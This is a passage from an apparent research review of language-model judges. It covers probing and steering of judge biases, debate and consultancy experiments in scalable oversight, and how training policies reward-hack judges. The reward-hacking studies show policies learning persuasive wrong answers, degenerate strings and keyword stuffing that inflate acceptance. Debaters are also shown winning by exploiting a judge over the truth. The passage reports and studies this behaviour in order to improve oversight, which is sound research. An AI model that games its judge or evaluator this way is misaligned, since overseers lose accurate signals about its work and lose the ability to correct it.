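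Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while probes on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Part of the probes' score comes from surface features such as length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, likewise found that probes usually agreed with experts better than the judges' scores did.

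The gap between probes and verdicts nearly disappears on JudgeBench, where the pairs pose difficult questions with objectively right answers. Verdicts averaged over both orders were right 54.5% of the time, and probes 54.8%. Probes also had no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. So judges may well fail on hard questions because they lack the knowledge, while on pairs with misleading surface features their activations contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect. Even for those pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a probe doesn't establish that the judge used the information someone can extract from its activations.

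Researchers have to change a judge's activations to find out what drives its verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in activation space for each of several cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Adding a cue's direction while the judge read an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Using a different cue's direction had some effect, but less than half that of the matching one.

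These steering tests used unfavourable cues, which had a much larger effect than favourable ones on all seven judges in the study. On a scale from 1 to 10, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 on average, and favourable ones raised them by 0.02. One favourable cue, a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, did clearly raise scores. No one seems to have run the same kind of test on a full argument for a wrong answer, so it is unknown whether such an argument works through the same directions as a one-line claim.

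### How one judge can be both too yielding and too stubborn

In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong factual answers that came with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, but in the one by Lee and colleagues it often did not follow a swapped reference. The choice of questions explains much of this difference. Lee and colleagues kept only swapped references that every judge considered wrong, so the judge always had a prior belief about the answer. Tu and colleagues used whatever mistakes the answering model made, including many on questions where the judge may have had no firm belief.

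The same trust in text can lead a judge to yield or resist, depending on its prior belief. Suppose a judge treats a fluent argument as four times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. The argument raises the judge's confidence in the answer to 80% if it starts at 50%, but only to about 4% if it starts at 1%. The judge is wrong to use a factor of four when the writer can argue equally well for either answer. The argument then gives the judge almost no information, so the factor should be close to one.

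Results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this account. The claim of careful revision raised the scores it gave by 0.41 points on grade-school maths and by 1.15 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

To explain why Zhou's judge was easy to persuade even though it could solve most of the problems, the account must also distinguish answers a model can recall from answers it has to work out. A model can recall that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 as soon as it reads the claim, but it has to work out a multi-step sum. Until it does, it has no answer of its own to weigh against the candidate's. Making the judge commit to an answer first gives it one, but the judge then resists good arguments as well as bad ones. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) gives a programming example in which the judge's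 own solution failed to reject badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one of two runs, the candidates that judge selected settled at exactly the same score.

The evidence therefore favours the view that judges trust arguments by default, and that this trust is limited by any belief they already hold or have worked out. A judge is easier to persuade when it doesn't know the answer, but knowing the answer doesn't fully protect it. The alternative account, that judges simply continue the reasoning they read, is harder to rule out. Cai and colleagues found that filler and mismatched explanations didn't raise acceptance, but both accounts predict this result because neither kind of text supports the answer.

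Cutting off a false derivation just before its conclusion could separate these explanations. A judge that continues what it reads should finish the derivation and accept 205 almost as often as before, while a judge that relies on stated claims should accept it less often. It would also help to measure how firmly a judge holds its answer to each question, then vary the strength of the opposing argument on those questions. None of these studies did that, and most of their judges are older or smaller than current models. GPT-5's results suggest that judges' resistance to reference answers, at least, may already be declining.

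## Experiments in which advocates argue before a model judge

A consultancy is the purest test of how easily arguments persuade a judge. Nobody contradicts the single advocate, the consultant, and in some experiments the judge can't see the evidence either. Experimenters usually assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. If accepting means choosing the consultant's answer, the judge's accuracy is then

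½ · (TPR + 1 − FPR).

If a judge always believes the consultant, its TPR and FPR are both 100% and it is right half the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy near 50% can therefore mean either that the judge learned nothing from the consultant or that it believed whatever the consultant said. Debate is the best-known proposed remedy.

### Why an opponent might help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents to debate each other. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In the walking example, the advocate for 205 might write a page of reasoning, but the advocate for 200 only has to point to the line where 5 times 40 becomes 205, and the judge can check just that line.

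OpenAI, where the proposal originated, explains that debaters can narrow a long dispute to ever simpler factual questions until the judge can settle one directly. Suppose a debater misreports the result of a calculation with a million steps. Its opponent asks for the halfway result. At least one half must contain an error, so the opponent picks that half and asks for the result at its midpoint. After 20 rounds of this, the judge has a single step to check. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to a manageable amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

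Perfect play is a strong assumption because it requires the opponent to know which half contains the error. A dishonest debater may be able to build what theorists call an obfuscated argument, a long series of plausible steps whose flaw neither side can find without an infeasible amount of computation. The honest debater knows that something is wrong, since the conclusion is false, but can't show the judge a specific error.

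*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the main theoretical reply, the "prover–estimator" debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each one, so the estimator never has to find a flaw. The prover then disputes one of those estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

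Debate doesn't help if the judge predictably gets the final small claim wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a theoretical result that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

The signal-detection model gives a simpler account of what an opponent can do. Suppose the judge picks whichever of two answers looks better supported, and the advocates add a_R standard deviations of apparent support to the right answer and a_W to the wrong one. If the judge's impressions of the two answers vary independently, the chance that it picks the right answer is

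Φ[(d′ + a_R − a_W) / √2],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Only the difference between the advocates matters. If both add the same amount, the added support cancels, however large it is, and a judge with Cai and colleagues' average d′ stays at 65%. If the advocate for the right answer adds one standard deviation more than the other, accuracy rises to 86%. If the advocate for the wrong answer does, it falls to 37%.

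Adding an opposing advocate therefore removes the general rise in acceptance that embedded arguments cause. It makes the judge more accurate than it would be alone only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, which is an empirical question.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The advocates could read the passage, while the judge had to rely on what they quoted from it. With the most persuasive advocates, accuracy was:

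| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Non-expert humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Model judges seem to do poorly in consultancy because they accept the consultant's answer too often. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions that the model judge in an earlier study, apparently this one, accepted it about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, an accuracy of 54% implies that the judge accepted about 94% of correct answers (the TPR) and 86% of wrong ones (the FPR). These figures are rough because the talk gives the 90% only in passing. The talk also reports that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

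Without an advocate, the model judges did no better than guessing between two answers, so their d′ was about zero. By the formula, to reach 76% accuracy, the advocate for the right answer must add about one standard deviation more support than its opponent. Khan and colleagues found that the most persuasive debaters were comparatively better at arguing for right answers. This makes sense when advocates can quote a passage, because the passage usually contains better evidence for the right answer.

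A less encouraging explanation is that chat models are bad at arguing for things they know to be false. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment on debates about code that another team had to drop, mainly because it couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. If the truth wins because models argue poorly for falsehoods, the advantage could disappear with a model that lies well.

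*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In these tasks, the advocates were stronger models than the judge but saw no text that was hidden from it. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random. Consultancy is easy to beat under those conditions, because a credulous judge's accuracy falls towards 50% when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question without advocates, which is a fairer comparison.

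### Debates about answers the judge can check

In two tests from 2026, the judge also had access to all the information, but the advocates could choose what to argue. No consultant was therefore artificially weakened by having to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The two tests' results seem to conflict at first.

In the earlier test, published in February, Elasky and Nakasako used GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B as debaters and the smaller GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 4B as judges. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate ones in only 1. Showing the judge only the answers, without speeches, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

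The worst result came when two GPT-5 mini debaters each wrote their own program and the judge, GPT-5 nano, could accept both, one or neither. The judge's false positive rate was 30% when it saw only the programs, 39% when each debater argued separately for its own program (consultancy), and 90% when the two debated. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time in consultancy and 11% in debate. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge that sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

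The formula leaves out this case. Support for two rival answers cancels only when the judge has to choose between them and one is right. If both can be wrong, the judge needs a threshold for accepting any answer, and two fluent advocates can push both answers over it. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team explains that it abandoned the benchmark behind these programming problems because too many of its correctness labels were wrong. Those labels may account for some of the false acceptances, but they would inflate the FPR in every format, so they don't easily explain a jump from 39% to 90%.

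By May, Elasky and colleagues had a more positive result with a different format. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared this format with consultancy, which is identical except that it has no critic. The tasks were 976 contest programming problems and 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

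The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 for right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of just summarising the speeches:

| Debater → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B → 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
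| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B → 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B → Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the code tasks, so the benefit there came from independent criticism rather than extra text. A simpler prompt halved the Qwen gain to 7.3 points, so that gain depends partly on the prompt.

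Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic claims. In the bottom two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking once it had a critic. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the five pairs can't show which one matters more. The smaller judges' behaviour is still worrying, because the criticism seems to have replaced the checking it was supposed to encourage.

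The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the opinion of a better grader. That is useful when the critic is honest, but the result doesn't show how the same judge would respond to an equally capable critic trying to mislead it.

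### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Training would teach a model to write whatever wins. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, approximated that pressure without training a model. For each of 28 questions in code, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 52,000 texts per question. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6 35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether each solution was right, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

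The group could then calculate the effect of choosing the best of n samples without drawing new ones. If a pool holds N solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, the chance of choosing the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because its goal is the lowest score. This study measured how often the chosen solution was correct, while the others measured how often the judge was correct.

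On the code questions, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest raised scores but lowered accuracy. With a critic added, stronger selection raised accuracy instead. A rebuttal helped further on code and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Letting the proposer reason at greater length, to match the length of the debate, didn't produce the same gains on code or puzzles, but it did better than debate on formal proofs.

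Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, had no detectable effect beyond that of having a critic. The experiment used 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that most of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging the judge's score over several ordinary ones, and little from selecting the most adversarial.

In one example of a persuasive critique, the problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk on a tree needs to visit every point, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample. For the smallest interesting case, a centre with two branches of one step each, the formula gives 6. A strong critique stated that the right figure was 4, and the judge's probability that the solution was correct fell to zero. A weak critique examined the same case, calculated 6, and left the probability at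 59%.

Both critiques were wrong. The walk takes 5 steps on average: one to reach a branch, one to return, and three more to reach the other branch, because each attempt has an even chance of going the wrong way. The strong critique was right that the formula fails but gave a false reason, and the judge accepted it anyway. The critic could not reason before writing, and the judge had to answer in one word. When the group let the judge reason first, the overall results for debates barely changed.

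### Legal cases with two advocates

Advocates in court are rarely equally good. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, extended their April study of how much this affects a model judge's decisions. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither outcome was clearly right. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, with two different advocates assigned to the sides at random.

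Because of the random assignment, every advocate would win about half its cases if verdicts depended only on the merits. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, this measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, which means the more successful advocate won 58–70% of trials on average. In each judge's most unequal pair, that share ranged from 63% to over 90%. The averages are slightly inflated because the measure ignores which advocate was ahead, so chance differences don't cancel out. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge whose verdicts didn't depend on the advocates would still score about 0.04.

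A low score can also mean that the judge can't tell good arguments from bad. To find out, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, and in a separate test they turned the cases into a consultancy. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, and then decided it afresh with one argument, by GPT-5.1, for the opposite outcome:

| Judge | Better advocate's average share of wins | Decisions reversed by one-sided argument | Decisions changed by swapping the order |
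|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 70% | 93% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano reversed 82% of its decisions when it was given only one side's argument, and 58% when the same two arguments swapped places. With two advocates, it looks as independent as the three strongest judges because it could hardly tell the advocates apart, so their opposing arguments cancelled out. The three strongest judges mostly kept to their own judgment of a case, even when they were given only the argument against it. Qwen3 32B could tell the advocates apart but leaned only weakly toward either side on its own, so it sided with the better advocate.

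Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11% of its decisions when it met a one-sided argument on a fresh reading, but 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. This pushback effect largely disappears when two parties argue, because there is no single user to agree with.

Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, reasoning that this would help a weak advocate catch up if content mattered most. The summary narrowed the gap between advocates for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, the same model argued both sides, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, with 51–68% of the cases. Legal content therefore matters, but knowing the arguments that had persuaded real appeal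 judges usually raised the win rate by only a few percentage points.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges may respond to something that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings can't establish what a good argument is.

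Some judges responded to the number of separate points each side made, which has little to do with merit. The four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more points, which won 55–59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. An advocate who knew which model was judging could exploit this. The outcome often depended on who was arguing, but because the cases have no agreed answers, the study can't show whether the better advocates led the judges to worse decisions.

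### What is left when the arguments cancel

If two advocates are equally persuasive, the judge should fall back on its prior belief, and an experiment by Carro and colleagues shows this happening. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, gave it either a true or a false belief about the general topic before it read any arguments.

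| Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy | Before → after consultancy | Before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Given a true belief | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| Given a false belief | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

A single consultant moved the judge away from its starting belief, whether that belief was true or false. With two advocates, the judge moved slightly back towards it. The opponent kept judges that were right from being misled, but also kept those that were wrong from being corrected. Because the prompt set the starting belief, a judge that kept to it may simply have been following instructions. Some other models behaved differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate.

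When models judged without prompted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and made no clear difference to four other proprietary models. It lowered the accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. Human judges improved from 41% to 58% after debate and did not improve after consultancy. But 58% is not far above guessing, and the debate group had started unusually low.

Opposing advocates most reliably cancel out each other's persuasion when exactly one of two answers is right, the advocates have similar skill, and the judge can tell their arguments apart. The verdict then depends on the judge's own knowledge and any advantage that comes from arguing for the right answer. That advantage was large when advocates could quote a passage hidden from the judge, and sometimes large when a capable critic could point to a specific error. Without such evidence, a judge mostly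 keeps any firm view it already has and otherwise follows the more skilled advocate.

Equal skill between advocates is the condition that is least safe to assume in oversight. Debate experiments usually ensure it by using the same model on both sides, and the legal cases show how much the outcome can depend on the advocate when skill is unequal. Training may also change the balance, since a debater can learn either to find real errors or to exploit the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judge accuracy rose by 4 points after debate training, but the model was again arguing against itself.

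## What a policy learns when a judge is its reward

In most of the experiments with fixed answers or debates, a researcher decided what kind of argument the judge would read. In training, the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone deciding what kind of argument the answers should contain. If the judge accepts some wrong answers, the policy can increase its reward by writing more answers like those. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

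### How training arrives at a persuasive error

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer. In the simplest case, it gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
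4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the policy can't solve the walking problem, and all eight of its answers are wrong. Seven are muddled, and the judge rejects them. The eighth sets out the multiplication neatly and ends with 205, and the judge accepts it. Its advantage is about 2.5, while each of the others gets −0.35. The update makes every feature of the eighth answer more likely, including its tidy layout and confident last line. On the next question, the policy can reuse the style of a worked solution but not the number 205. Over thousands of questions, it keeps whatever features raise acceptance on many of them. No step checks whether an answer is correct, and the policy can learn these features without any intention to deceive.

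A right answer would have earned the same reward, so training on a judge's verdicts can also improve a policy that sometimes finds right answers. But when the policy can't solve a question, all the reward goes to wrong answers. Even if a policy were right on 20% of its attempts at every question, 17% of groups of eight attempts would contain only wrong answers. The share would be higher if its successes were concentrated on easy questions.

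Persuasion may also be easier to learn than the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems, using either a judge's verdicts or the true answers as the reward. With the true answers, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference in reward was much smaller with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills apply to only some of them.

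### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge can have many weaknesses, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which one a policy will find. A pattern earns reward only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded in each step.

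Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2. The policy will probably exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

The 14 kinds of pattern in this study were degenerate strings rather than arguments, and included lone punctuation marks, random characters and text imitating a system message. A few contained a claim that the answer was correct, like the one-line comments in the code experiment, but no answer. The judges had the correct answer to compare with, but some still accepted these strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer on 85% of the maths problems.

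Only 19 of the 174,760 answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote by itself contained such a string. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of a small set of fine-tuning examples. They changed which pattern got which share from run to run, so that the patterns the judge scored highly weren't always the most common. They then trained the policy for 300 steps of GRPO.

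The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in 2. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, the prediction recorded before training was right every time.

Exposure helped less in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the main comparison, exposure ranked a pattern the policy exploited above one it didn't 97% of the time, compared with 94% for false-positive rate alone. The 12 runs also came from only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

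A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to check maths answers, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

A pattern must also do better than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the average push that training gives a pattern is proportional to

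p·(FPR − q) / √[q(1 − q)],

where p is the pattern's frequency and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on it. A pattern grows only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the answers. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and an accepted string earned well under half the advantage.

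The formula also explains why one pattern sometimes replaced another. When the first pattern fills most of the policy's answers, q rises to the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then become more common. Blocking the first pattern with a rule may not help for long. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the previously dominant pattern, the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

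Lyu and colleagues didn't test fluent wrong solutions, but the same arithmetic suggests that many of these would earn rewards from the start of training. In Zhou's main experiment, 79% of the policy's answers were wrong before training, and the judge accepted 65% of those, so more than half of all answers were errors that earned a reward without anyone planting them. But the judge accepted 72% of answers overall, so a typical wrong answer was accepted slightly less often than average and would have become less common. Only the wrong answers that the judge accepted more than 72% of the time would have become more common.

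### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Zhou's training runs started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that served as both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this and repeated the experiment three times.

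On 1,319 new questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The judge's error rates make this less surprising. Before training, about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. So both answers in most pairs were probably wrong, and the policy could learn only what made the judge accept one of them.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original judge score the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, so added length doesn't explain the increase.

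A control experiment used the same training method, but the preferred answers were those that exactly matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the judge's verdict was the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in the same comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The reward, rather than the training method, therefore caused the inflated acceptance.

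The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training. These are the results from one of the three runs:

| Judge | FPR, before → after | TPR, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% | 1.4 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% | 1.4 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 1.2 → 0.5 |
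| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% | 0.7 → 0.2 |

Zhou's training had a worse effect than the explanations that Cai and colleagues added, which left discriminability about the same. The training made wrong answers look better without doing the same for right ones, so every judge lost much of its ability to tell them apart, and changing the threshold cannot restore that ability.

Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou rewarded the policy only if judges from three model families all accepted an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to a judge outside the panel, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which went from accepting 56% of them to accepting 85%. Zhou prevented the inflation by making the judge commit to its own answer first, at least on problems the judge could solve.

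The main weakness of this experiment is the rigid answer format, which suppressed the policies' reasoning. When the policies could reason, they got 76–88% of the questions right, and the gap after training was only 9–13 points. Zhou regards the restriction as a way to imitate problems at the limit of a policy's ability. That is reasonable, but a policy that isn't allowed to reason may make cruder mistakes than one that reasons at length and fails. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small.

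The effect doesn't appear in every run, even under these conditions. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, and an accuracy of about 24%, acceptance rose by 16–21 points in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. The answers in those three runs became longer, unlike Qwen's, so the two models probably found different ways to persuade their judges.

### A better judge or a bigger lead

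In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of grade-school problems and let them reason normally. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy initially solved 33% of the problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61%. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and didn't change during training. They saw the problem and the worked solution, but not the correct answer, and had to classify the solution as right or wrong immediately.

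None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as the judge, acceptance reached 100% while the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

Rewarding the true answer raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points when true answers were rewarded, which could be chance. It may have been unable to learn much in such a short training run, whatever the reward.

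One of the errors closely resembles the walking example. In a problem where three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution.

Wang also tried to find out what makes a judge easy to hack. One theory is that the judge's lead over the policy matters most. Another is that the judge's own quality matters, regardless of the policy. Wang measured quality as the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and measured depth of hacking as

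(FPR after training − FPR before) / (1 − FPR before),

which is 0 if training doesn't raise the false-positive rate and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer.

Better judges were hacked less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 between judge quality and hacking depth. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the policy was only −0.30, which could be chance. In one planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. The smaller judge was still hacked to a depth of 0.5 in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger one. This contradicts the theory that the lead determines the speed of hacking, but 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of judge quality statistically.

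A judge's size only roughly predicts its resistance. Larger judges were more resistant within each model family, but three judges with 7–8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo 2) when they judged the small policy. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers, up from around a fifth.

The usual worry in oversight is a policy far more capable than its judge, and Wang's results provide little evidence about that case. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues did find that policies hacked their judge faster after the researchers weakened it, but weakening the judge reduced both its quality and its lead over the policy.

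### Selection and prompt search without training

Optimisation can find a judge's errors without changing a model's weights. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reason at length and write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. The same model then judged them. With one program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When Zhou picked the judge's favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points.

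Some of that increase is automatic, because picking a program that the judge accepts raises the acceptance rate no matter how good the judge is. More importantly, the pass rate on the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge still had a gap of 38 points. The wording of the instructions could matter as much as the model. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B went from −11 points with a strict prompt to +72 with a lenient one. These policies could reason freely, so the rigid answer format can't explain all of Zhou's results.

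Prompt optimisers, which are programs that rewrite prompts, can exploit a judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave a lot of weight to certain keywords when it assessed a model's explanations. The optimiser eventually added an instruction to start every explanation with a fixed passage full of those keywords, which raised the scores but added no meaning.

### A stronger judge that was fooled as well

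Researchers can count the errors in maths and code, but most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so researchers often use a stronger judge in place of a known correct answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the stronger judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then used the small judges to reward three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the strong judge's reasoning before scoring.

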